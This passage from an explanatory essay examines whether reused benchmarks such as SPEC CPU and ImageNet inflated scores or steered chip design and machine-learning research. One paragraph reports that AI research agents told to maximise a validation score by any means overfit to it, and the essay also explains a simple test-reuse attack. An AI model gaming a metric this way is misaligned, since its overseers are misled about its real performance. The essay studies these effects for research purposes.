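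Li and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they compared two generations of SPEC with DCPerf, a suite modelled on the services of very large data centres, and with AI agents that write code or search the web. For the agents, they measured the software that coordinates the work, not the language model. The last column of the table counts misses in a second small store, which holds recent translations of instruction addresses.

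| Workload | Instruction-cache misses per thousand instructions | Address-translation misses per million instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CPU 2017, integer | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| CPU 2026, integer | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| AI agents | 4.0 | 14.7 |
| DCPerf | 17.4 | 76.3 |

On average, DCPerf programs miss the instruction cache about 16 times as often as those in CPU 2017 and almost 8 times as often as those in CPU 2026, though one CPU 2026 program, which simulates problems in relativity, comes close to some of the DCPerf programs. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) also notes that earlier studies summarise each program with one value per measure, which can hide a program that waits for instructions during only part of its run. DCPerf is itself a benchmark, and a small company's server may behave quite differently. But a sixteenfold difference is too large for these details to explain.

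It is harder to show that this led to worse processors. The Intel and AMD server chips that Li and colleagues tested, released between 2017 and 2024, all have a 32-kilobyte first-level instruction cache. Over the same period, both companies enlarged the first-level data cache from 32 to 48 kilobytes and doubled the second-level cache. Designers guided by programs that seldom miss the instruction cache would be expected to make these choices, but first-level caches also have to be small to be fast, and a larger second-level cache holds instructions as well as data. Ampere and NVIDIA both helped to develop CPU 2026, yet their chips have 64-kilobyte instruction caches, so exposure to SPEC evidently did not force every designer to the same choice.

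Prefetchers, circuits that predict what a program will need next and fetch it early, show more directly how an old suite could mislead a designer. On an Intel Ice Lake server, turning them on raised the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 13 percent on DCPerf and 15 percent on CPU 2026, but by only 6 percent on CPU 2017. An architect who relied on CPU 2017 would have underestimated the benefit to a data centre by about half. The mismatch was smaller on an AMD server, where 64 cores shared the same memory bandwidth that served 40 on the Intel chip and the prefetchers added 4 percent or less on all three suites.

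SPEC's developers largely accept the criticism. Madhav and colleagues write that earlier suites consisted mostly of programs limited by calculation or data access, and that they deliberately added some slowed by instruction fetching or branch prediction. But their selection rules, which make results repeatable across machines, also exclude much of what makes server software hard to run. The developers aim for programs that spend at least 95 percent of their time in their own code, remove many calls to the operating system, and reject programs that depend heavily on disks.

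### Do new programs change the ranking?

The change from CPU 2017 to CPU 2026 can show whether designers fitted processors too closely to particular programs. All the programs in the new suite have new code and inputs, including the nine that kept their old names. A chip tuned to quirks of the old programs should do worse relative to other chips on the new suite than it did on the old one.

Three recent processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA mostly kept their relative standing in an early test of SPEC CPU 2026. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* compares their scores on the new suite and its predecessor. With one copy of each integer program running, each chip's new score was between 55 and 58 percent of its old one. The drop itself means little because the suites use different scales, but the percentages were close enough that no chip gained or lost more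 than about 5 percent against another. The floating-point results differed more. Intel's new score was 54 percent of its old one and NVIDIA's was 46 percent, so NVIDIA's chip lost about 15 percent relative to Intel's. The differences were smaller with many copies running at once.

Three chips can finish in only six orders, so an unchanged order is weak evidence by itself. The near-identical integer percentages are more informative. The runs were unofficial and used one open-source compiler, and ServeTheHome expected manufacturers to get better results with their own. Using the same compiler is an advantage here because it excludes most of the vendors' compiler tricks, so the results are closer to a comparison of hardware.

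Li and colleagues found that Intel's Sapphire Rapids beat the older Ice Lake by 13 percent per copy on the CPU 2017 integer programs, but by only 7 percent on those of CPU 2026. The newer chip's lead therefore nearly halved on the new programs. Some of that drop may be due to score inflation built into the hardware, and some to a different mix of work, since the median CPU 2026 program uses almost twice as much memory. Comparing a single pair of chips isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

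These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the integer rankings depended on quirks of particular CPU 2017 programs. They are much weaker evidence about whether SPEC steered design, because the new suite shares many of the old one's omissions. Both consist of compiled programs that make little use of the operating system. If twenty years of SPEC targets had led companies to neglect instruction fetching, their chips could still do well on both.

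The manufacturers could also have studied some of the new programs long before the suite came out, because SPEC collected candidates between 2020 and 2023 and employees of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are among Madhav's co-authors. Ranking the same chips on DCPerf, or on the speed of real services, would better test whether designing chips for SPEC had hurt their performance in servers.

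## Did repeated use of ImageNet inflate its scores?

When SPEC replaced its programs in 2026, three recent processors mostly kept their relative standing. In 2019 researchers ran a similar check on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. By then developers had spent most of a decade comparing models on the same 50,000 photographs. The worry was adaptive overfitting, score inflation that occurs when developers repeatedly choose among models by their results on the same test set.

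### The dataset and the challenge

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Most research uses a subset from an annual contest that began in 2010. The contest's organisers counted entrants from more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

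The contest has 1,000 categories. Entrants train a model on about 1.3 million labelled images and can check it on 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. The official test set is another 100,000 images, whose labels the organisers keep secret. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first answer matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its first five answers.

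The contest ranked entrants by top-5 error. The winner's error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 16.4 percent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. By 2015 it was 3.57 percent, lower than a trained person's error of about 5 percent. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winner's error was 2.25 percent.

Outside the contest, researchers mostly reported results on the validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, says that most of its experiments used the validation set as the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found the same practice in the official example code for PyTorch, a popular toolkit. The code checks a model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and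 keeps the version that scores best. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

### What reuse could cost

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians advise locking them away. The harm this can do depends on how developers choose their models.

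A score on 50,000 images is an estimate of how a model would do on all similar images, and luck in the choice of images makes it slightly too high or too low. For one model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of images. For k models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

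ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for 1,000 models and 1.3 for a million. ε grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm. The formula also gives a larger ε than necessary. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated the probabilities more exactly for models with 75.6 percent accuracy. They found that developers could test 257,397 such models, rather than the roughly 550 the formula allows, and still be 95 percent sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

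This assumes that developers choose their k models before they see any scores. If they use earlier scores to design later models, the guarantee no longer holds, and the worst-case error is on the order of √(k/n), or about 14 points for 1,000 models.

A simple attack on a test with 50,000 yes-or-no questions shows how this can happen. Someone submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and luck typically moves each score about 0.2 points above or below 50 percent. The attacker then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50 percent, so all the lists now score slightly above 50 percent on this test. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages and scores about 54.5 percent, but it would score about 50 percent on new questions, so the whole gain is inflation. The gain is smaller than the 14 points given by the √(k/n) rule because that rule ignores constant factors.

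ImageNet is harder to attack because each image has 1,000 possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that with m classes the worst-case inflation is at most about the larger of √(k ln(n)/(mn)) and k/n, again ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors. For 1,000 submissions to ImageNet, the larger term is k/n, or 2 points.

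### A second test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to measure the effect of repeated use. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the category.

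The researchers mixed some of ImageNet's own validation images into the grids to measure how often workers selected the originals. For each category, they then picked ten new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies. They removed wrongly labelled images by hand, and the final set had 10,000 images.

They tested models from the whole decade, and top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The table shows five of the models.

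| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The best models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than AlexNet did. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest record of earlier results to learn from. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images was about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images went with about 1.11 points on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*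 (2025) calls this consistency remarkable and cites similar evidence from Kaggle, a competition website.

These results rule out the worst form of overfitting, in which scores keep rising while real accuracy does not improve, but they are weaker evidence against milder forms. Recht and colleagues accept that reuse might have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would not affect the slope or the ranking.

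Harder new images could also partly explain a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues offer a model in which each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them, following a normal curve. In this model, making every image harder by the same amount takes more points from a network in the middle of the scale than from one near the top. If harder images account for all of AlexNet's fall from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, the same increase in difficulty would lower PNASNet from 82.9 to 73.7 percent, but it scored 72.2. Each new score is uncertain by about one point, so the difference may be chance, but a point or so of extra inflation in the later models would be hard to detect in these data.

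### An error in the replication

The choice of images had a large effect on the scores, even though all the images came from the same pool and had correct labels. Models scored 11.8 points lower on the main version than on the original. Recht and colleagues also built a version from the images that workers selected most often, and models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original. This difference of about 14 points is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

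Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the main version was harder than its selection frequencies suggested. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select an image. One that 60 percent of people would select has a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. The Flickr pool probably contained many unclear images, so some of those with eight votes had received them by chance. ImageNet's images had already passed a similar filter years earlier, so one with eight votes was more likely to be an image that most people would select. This is the first of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, selecting for the errors in a measure, except that here it misled the people checking the benchmark.

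Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads each time and look like a match. Flipping them again would test this, and the researchers did the equivalent by having 40 new workers judge each image. On average, workers selected the original images 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent. In the earlier data, the new images had been selected more often, at 73 percent compared with 71 percent for the originals.

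The researchers then estimated how the models would have done if the two sets had really matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Those 3.6 points include any inflation from reuse and the effect of any other differences between the two sets of images, and the data can't separate them. Unless the new images were easier in some way that selection frequency misses, reuse inflated the average score by at most about 5 points, and possibly by almost nothing.

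### Why reuse did so little harm

One reason repeated use inflated ImageNet scores so little is that the models were alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent. A test set that happens to suit one model also suits similar ones, so picking the best of 1,000 near-copies inflates the score only a little. They calculated that this similarity let developers safely test about four times as many models.

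Another possible reason is that researchers mostly ignore results that don't clearly improve on the previous best, as Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt argued in 2015. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows why this would help. Suppose a team tests 50 models, learns only whether each one beats its best so far, and records seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 tests in about 14 million ways. The final model is then one of at most 14 million possibilities, so the formula for models chosen in advance applies again. For 50,000 images, it gives an error of at most 1.4 points.

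Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on AI research agents, which can start again with no memory of earlier results. The agents worked on eight tasks, including ImageNet, where they received scores on 25,000 of the validation images and never saw results on the other 25,000. They ran for up to several hundred rounds, and on every task the two sets of scores stayed close. Agents that learned only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well as those that saw the full score. The researchers also condensed the agents' methods into prompts of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which have little room for details of particular test images. Fresh agents given these prompts came within 5 percent of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

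The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data. So the small gaps in the main experiment depended on how the agents worked and what they had access to, and could grow if someone deliberately tried to raise the score.

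Fregonara and colleagues measured how much a single search on the test set inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks smaller than ImageNet, and compared picking the best of 30 settings on the test set with picking it on separate data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, tuning on the test set raised scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points and didn't change the ranking of the eight types of network. In almost half of the runs, both methods picked the same settings. The experiment doesn't show how much inflation builds up when many groups share a test set for years, but it makes tuning on ImageNet's validation images look less serious than textbooks suggest.

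Publishing only one number may also have limited overfitting by giving developers less information about the test set. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that when a benchmark reports several scores and users can choose how to weight them, many more models count as the best at something, and each new result reveals more about the test set. They simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. With a single overall score, the gap between results on the reused data and on fresh data reached about 4 points (averaging the 90th percentile for each benchmark). The gap reached about 8 points when the attacker could also see task-by-task results for models that no earlier model had beaten on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same overfitting.

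### The Baidu case

Developers could test their models on the 100,000 secret images only by submitting answers to a server, at most twice a week. In May 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round the limit by creating multiple accounts. A second notice in June named a team at the Chinese search company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

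Baidu's team had claimed a top-5 error of 4.58 percent, about 0.2 points better than its nearest rival, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*. The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for "this mistake" in a message published by ImageNet. Baidu then dismissed him, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Wu told a reporter that his team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless, according to AIwire (2015).

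The organisers said that extra submissions could help a team by letting it submit many similar versions of a model and report the one that scored best by chance, or by letting it use the test results to decide what to work on next.

Through the first advantage, breaking the limit probably gained the team only about 0.03 percentage points, and less if its models were similar. For a model with a 4.6 percent error rate, luck typically moves the result on 100,000 images by about 0.07 points. If the models were equally good and their luck were independent, the best of 200 would appear about 0.18 points better than it really was, and the best of 48 about 0.15 points better. But 0.15 points is most of Baidu's claimed lead, so even a team that obeyed the rule could have moved ahead of a close rival by luck. The second advantage may have been larger, but its size depends on how the team used the results,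 which the notices do not describe.

### Faults in the labels

Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, along with the rest of its method, when they built their test set. A model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would do well on the new images too, so their test set could not reveal this kind of inflation.

ImageNet's builders searched the internet for photographs of each category and asked workers whether each photograph showed that category, but not what else was in the picture. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. All of these are ImageNet categories, but only "desktop computer" counts as correct for those photographs.

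Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels for the validation images. They used six models to generate candidate labels and kept the original label wherever all six models' predictions matched it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each candidate and could accept more than one. A model's answer now counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

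The researchers split the models they tested into a weaker and a stronger half. A one-point gain on the old labels came with a 0.86-point gain on the new ones in the weaker half, but only a 0.51-point gain in the stronger half. Some slowdown is natural, because scores on the new labels were already higher and had less room to rise. But the researchers had more direct evidence that models had learned the labelling quirks.

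Researchers calculated how well a perfect observer would do if it recognised every object in a picture but had to guess which one the original label named. In the desktop computer category, it would score 29.9 percent, while two of the leading models scored 71.1 percent. The best models generally beat the perfect observer across 253 ambiguous categories, so they must have picked up clues to which object the label named, perhaps from how the photographer framed the picture.

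Models could have learned these clues from the training images, whose labels came from much the same procedure. This kind of inflation would therefore appear even without reuse of the test set, for example if each developer tested one model once on secret images.

Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled all 50,000 validation images, using seven trained annotators. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. They then tested ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid category. The table shows four of the ten. The last column covers the 2,763 images whose single correct label differs from the original.

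| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Images with a wrong original label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |

EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 are conventional supervised models, SigLIP2-g learned from images paired with text, and GPT-5.4 is a general language model that accepts images. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by only 0.05, which removed about a quarter of EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4. On the images whose original labels were wrong, the four models rank in the opposite order, and EVA-02 comes last of all ten models tested. It seems to have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. But the new labels may slightly favour language models, because annotators could see suggestions from such models when they checked their work.

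The corrected labels also changed the ranking. SigLIP2-g overtook EfficientNetV2, and another supervised model, DINOv3, dropped from fifth to seventh. But the order didn't change within any one kind of model, whether the four supervised models, the three trained on images and text, or the three language models.

ImageNet's rankings were therefore more reliable than its accuracy figures, at least among models of the same kind. But the claim that machines had overtaken people rested on the accuracy figures. The 2015 winner's top-5 error was about 1.4 percentage points lower than a trained person's, while Recht and colleagues changed average top-5 accuracy by 10 percentage points just by choosing different photographs from the same pool.

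## Did ImageNet decide what researchers and chip designers worked on?

ImageNet's rankings mostly held up on new photographs and corrected labels, but even a reliable ranking can draw researchers away from methods and problems that it doesn't reward. ImageNet did change what researchers worked on, and the first big change, in 2012, had benefits well beyond image recognition.

### The 2012 result

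AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate about 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. It was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were slow and difficult to train. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes AlexNet's design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Its developers could train a network that large because they used GPUs and had ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. Rival methods could not make as much use of either.

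The field changed quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) and notes that leading researchers founded a conference for it that year. Koch and Peterson estimate that deep learning publications began rising sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed level.

The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a stigma. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks like ImageNet. Koch and Peterson mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing, so deep learning would probably have spread anyway. But a 10-point lead on a test that sceptics all knew must have been hard for them to dismiss.

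### The case for shared tests

ImageNet's organisers followed an older model. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, wanted to know what the agency was getting for its spending on speech recognition. He proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings that were new to them. The most accurate team would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

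The first contest, in 1987, matched a system of hand-written rules against a statistical model. One of the model's builders told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided this kind of model as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

A shared test can therefore settle a dispute that years of argument have not, even in favor of an unfashionable method. Other researchers can see at once which ideas work and copy them without waiting for a theory to explain why. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, add that shared datasets let groups take part even if they can't afford to collect and label their own data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking.

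These are examples of success, and a field that spent ten years on a badly chosen test would be a less inspiring example. The case for ImageNet also depends on whether the gains made after AlexNet were useful beyond the benchmark.

### Did the gains carry over to other images?

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6 and 80.8 percent on twelve other datasets, including photographs of food, cars, flowers and pets. They did this in three ways. First, they left each trained network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. Second, they fine-tuned the networks, or continued training them on the new images. Third, they kept only the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and trained it from scratch.

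The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when the networks were left unchanged, 0.96 when they were fine-tuned and 0.55 when they were trained from scratch. The last figure was low mainly because of seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images. On the five larger datasets, the correlation for networks trained from scratch was 0.86.

The 0.99 correlation held only for networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training settings that the developers of the Inception networks had used and others had copied. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would not have noticed the harm they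 did elsewhere. They made networks that were not fine-tuned much less useful on other datasets, by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16. Fine-tuning removed most of this harm.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reported less encouraging results. They pointed out that all twelve datasets in the first study came from the web, as ImageNet does. They chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose and fine-tuned 19 networks on them. The table shows how much results improved for every 10 points of ImageNet accuracy gained, among networks with more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Each task has its own measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

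| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

On four of the six tasks, architectures developed after the VGG networks of 2014 brought little or no improvement. The low correlations make the exact slopes uncertain, and the trend for melanoma was stronger when Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy as the measure.

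Some tasks may have had no room for improvement. This probably explains the satellite image results, where every network above 60 percent on ImageNet scored more than 98.5 percent. It doesn't explain the eye disease results, which could be improved, but not by switching to newer architectures. The winner of a public contest on that task scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. Fang and colleagues raised their own scores by at least 0.03 with larger images, extra data and more varied training examples. Even with these changes, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 and a 152-layer version of the same design scored 0.890, although the deeper one is better on ImageNet.

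They also repeated part of the first study with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the difference probably lies in the datasets. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports an even sharper contrast between datasets, based on 500 randomly chosen architectures trained from scratch. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects but tended to do worse than the others on one called Powerline.

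### Would another benchmark have picked different winners?

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset about as large as ImageNet but otherwise deliberately different. It has 1,000 categories, none of them from ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each. The images come from a huge collection of captioned web pictures. A language model measured how closely each caption matched the dictionary definition of a category, and nobody checked the labels by hand. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 percent of the time.

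Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. They fixed the tuning rules in advance so that they could not keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, but the relative gains were almost identical. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, at 85 percent against 57 on ImageNet and roughly 60 against 40 on ImageNot.

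Researchers who had competed on ImageNot would therefore have recognised the same nine designs as improvements, but they might not have invented them. All nine were neural networks that had already succeeded on ImageNet. The experiment could not include designs that were dropped because they did badly on ImageNet, or that nobody tried.

ImageNot's pictures also come from the web, so its results don't contradict those of Fang and colleagues. The field's choice among large collections of web pictures seems to have mattered little, but its reliance on web pictures may have mattered a good deal. On four of the six practical tasks, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet score did. A benchmark made from such tasks might have favoured different work, such as finding better ways to vary the training examples.

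### Fewer datasets and fewer methods

Koch and colleagues measured how strongly researchers concentrated on a few datasets. They analysed 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, using an online catalogue called Papers With Code. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

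Between 2015 and 2020 the coefficient rose by about 0.11, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. By 2020 the median was 0.60, the score a task would have if researchers had used one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the median computer vision task, 72 percent of dataset use involved data created for another task, compared with 27 percent in language tasks. ImageNet, for example, became a common test for programs that generate images, although its creators had designed it for recognising and locating objects. Only about 7 percent of papers on image generation used datasets made for that purpose.

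Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need common tests to compare results and large datasets are expensive to build. Their data begin three years after AlexNet and don't show which problems researchers would otherwise have studied. They are good evidence that the field narrowed its tests, but provide little evidence of how much this harmed research.

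Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarks helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. If journals and conferences reward the highest accuracy, the safest career choice is to take the current best model and improve it slightly. Other qualities then get less attention. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these plots.

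Their own history suggests that benchmarks alone did not cause this. Accuracy contests spread from the late 1980s, yet for the next two decades several families of methods remained competitive, and different ones were popular at different times. The field narrowed only when large datasets and GPUs gave one family a decisive advantage. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their argument, calls the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which was deep learning's strength, and the networks were so hard to understand that researchers had few other ways to judge them.

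Research on other methods levelled off instead of collapsing. A method that stays at 1,000 papers a year while its field grows from 5,000 to 20,000 falls from 20 percent of the field's papers to 5 percent. Newcomers may have chosen deep learning because it worked better on the problems they cared about. Priorities did shift, but we can't tell from publication counts whether the shift was harmful, because that depends on what the neglected methods could have achieved.

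*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of benchmark tasks can also significantly change how algorithms perform relative to one another. Suppose method A scores 80, 75 and 60 on three tasks, and method B scores 76, 73 and 70. A leads by 3 points on the average of the first two tasks, but B leads on the average of all three, so leaving out the third task changes the winner, perhaps unintentionally. ImageNot suggests that ImageNet's ranking of architectures was less fragile than this, at least for web pictures. On practical datasets, rankings seem to depend much more on which dataset is chosen.

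*Position* (2026) makes the same complaint, arguing that the field should judge research by its ideas instead of marginal gains on a leaderboard. It warns that random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains researchers report. But DARPA's experience suggests why benchmarks are hard to replace, since experts had judged the statistical approach to speech by its ideas and dismissed it.

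### ResNet-50 and the design of AI chips

ImageNet also became a test of hardware. Chip companies advertised how many ImageNet photographs per second their products could classify with ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the design that won the 2015 contest, or how quickly those products could train the network to a set accuracy. The industry suite MLPerf adopted both tests.

Classifying one photograph with ResNet-50 takes roughly 4 billion multiplications and as many additions, so a chip that handles 2,000 photographs a second does about 16 trillion operations a second. Most of these operations are part of convolutions, in which the network slides small grids of numbers across the image. Software can compute convolutions as large matrix multiplications, so a chip that multiplies matrices quickly does well on this test, as it does on HPL.

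But hardware had influenced the research first. Manufacturers designed GPUs for video games, and in 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that the same chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is about ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. AlexNet partly fits this description, since its basic design had existed for more than twenty years before suitable chips and enough data made it a winner. This doesn't show that another method would have been better on different chips, although Hooker is right that it would be hard to find out.

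She also argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue unusual ideas. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, describe how this can happen. Engineers write highly optimised routines called kernels for the large operations that popular networks use. Networks built from those operations run very fast, but a researcher who needs a slightly different operation has to assemble it from existing ones that suit it poorly, or write a new kernel. Barham and Isard complain that engineers keep improving performance on "5-year-old benchmarks" while making new ideas harder to explore.

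Their example is the capsule network, whose units pass groups of numbers to one another instead of single numbers. This requires many small matrix operations in a pattern that the standard kernels don't handle well. Experiments can therefore take so long that a researcher might give up on capsules before learning whether they work. The example shows that the obstacle is real, but not that capsules would have succeeded without it.

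ImageNet is harder to blame for the chips themselves. Fast matrix multiplication also helps with speech, translation and recommendation systems, so manufacturers would have had good reason to add it even without ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is also a poor guide to what later chips needed. It has only about 25 million parameters and uses most of them many times on each photograph, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. A large language model has billions of parameters and, when it writes for a single user, has to read a large share of them for every word, so it needs much faster memory. AI chips have gained both larger and faster memories, which suggests that manufacturers followed their customers' needs rather than an old image test.

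ResNet-50 may have had more influence on software than on chip design, because engineers can tune a kernel for a particular network in weeks, as compiler writers did for SPEC. The case against the benchmark would be much stronger if there were evidence of a chip design that made sense only for ResNet-50.

### The move to transformers

The field's next major change also counts against the idea that ImageNet locked researchers into one kind of network. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network for text that can relate each word in a passage to every other word. Researchers later created the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats them like words. It comes third of nine in the ImageNet ranking that Salaudeen and Hardt used, ahead of ResNet and behind two newer convolutional networks. So a design from another field could compete on ImageNet with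 convolutional networks that researchers had spent years refining for it.

The transformer is consistent with Hooker's argument, because it also relies on large matrix multiplications and runs well on the same chips. Koch and Peterson see it as a further step towards monoculture. They note that its memory and computing needs grow with the square of the length of the text, and that researchers made essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021. If the field is locked in, it is locked in to large networks and the hardware that suits them, and ImageNet was only one of the tests on which those networks did best. To show that this was a mistake, someone would need to find an alternative that does better with similar investment in chips and software, and few have received it.

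## What pattern do the three histories share, and what does it predict?

ImageNet's effect on research is hard to separate from the effects of faster chips and more data, and the same is true of Linpack and SPEC. The three histories still have enough in common to compare.

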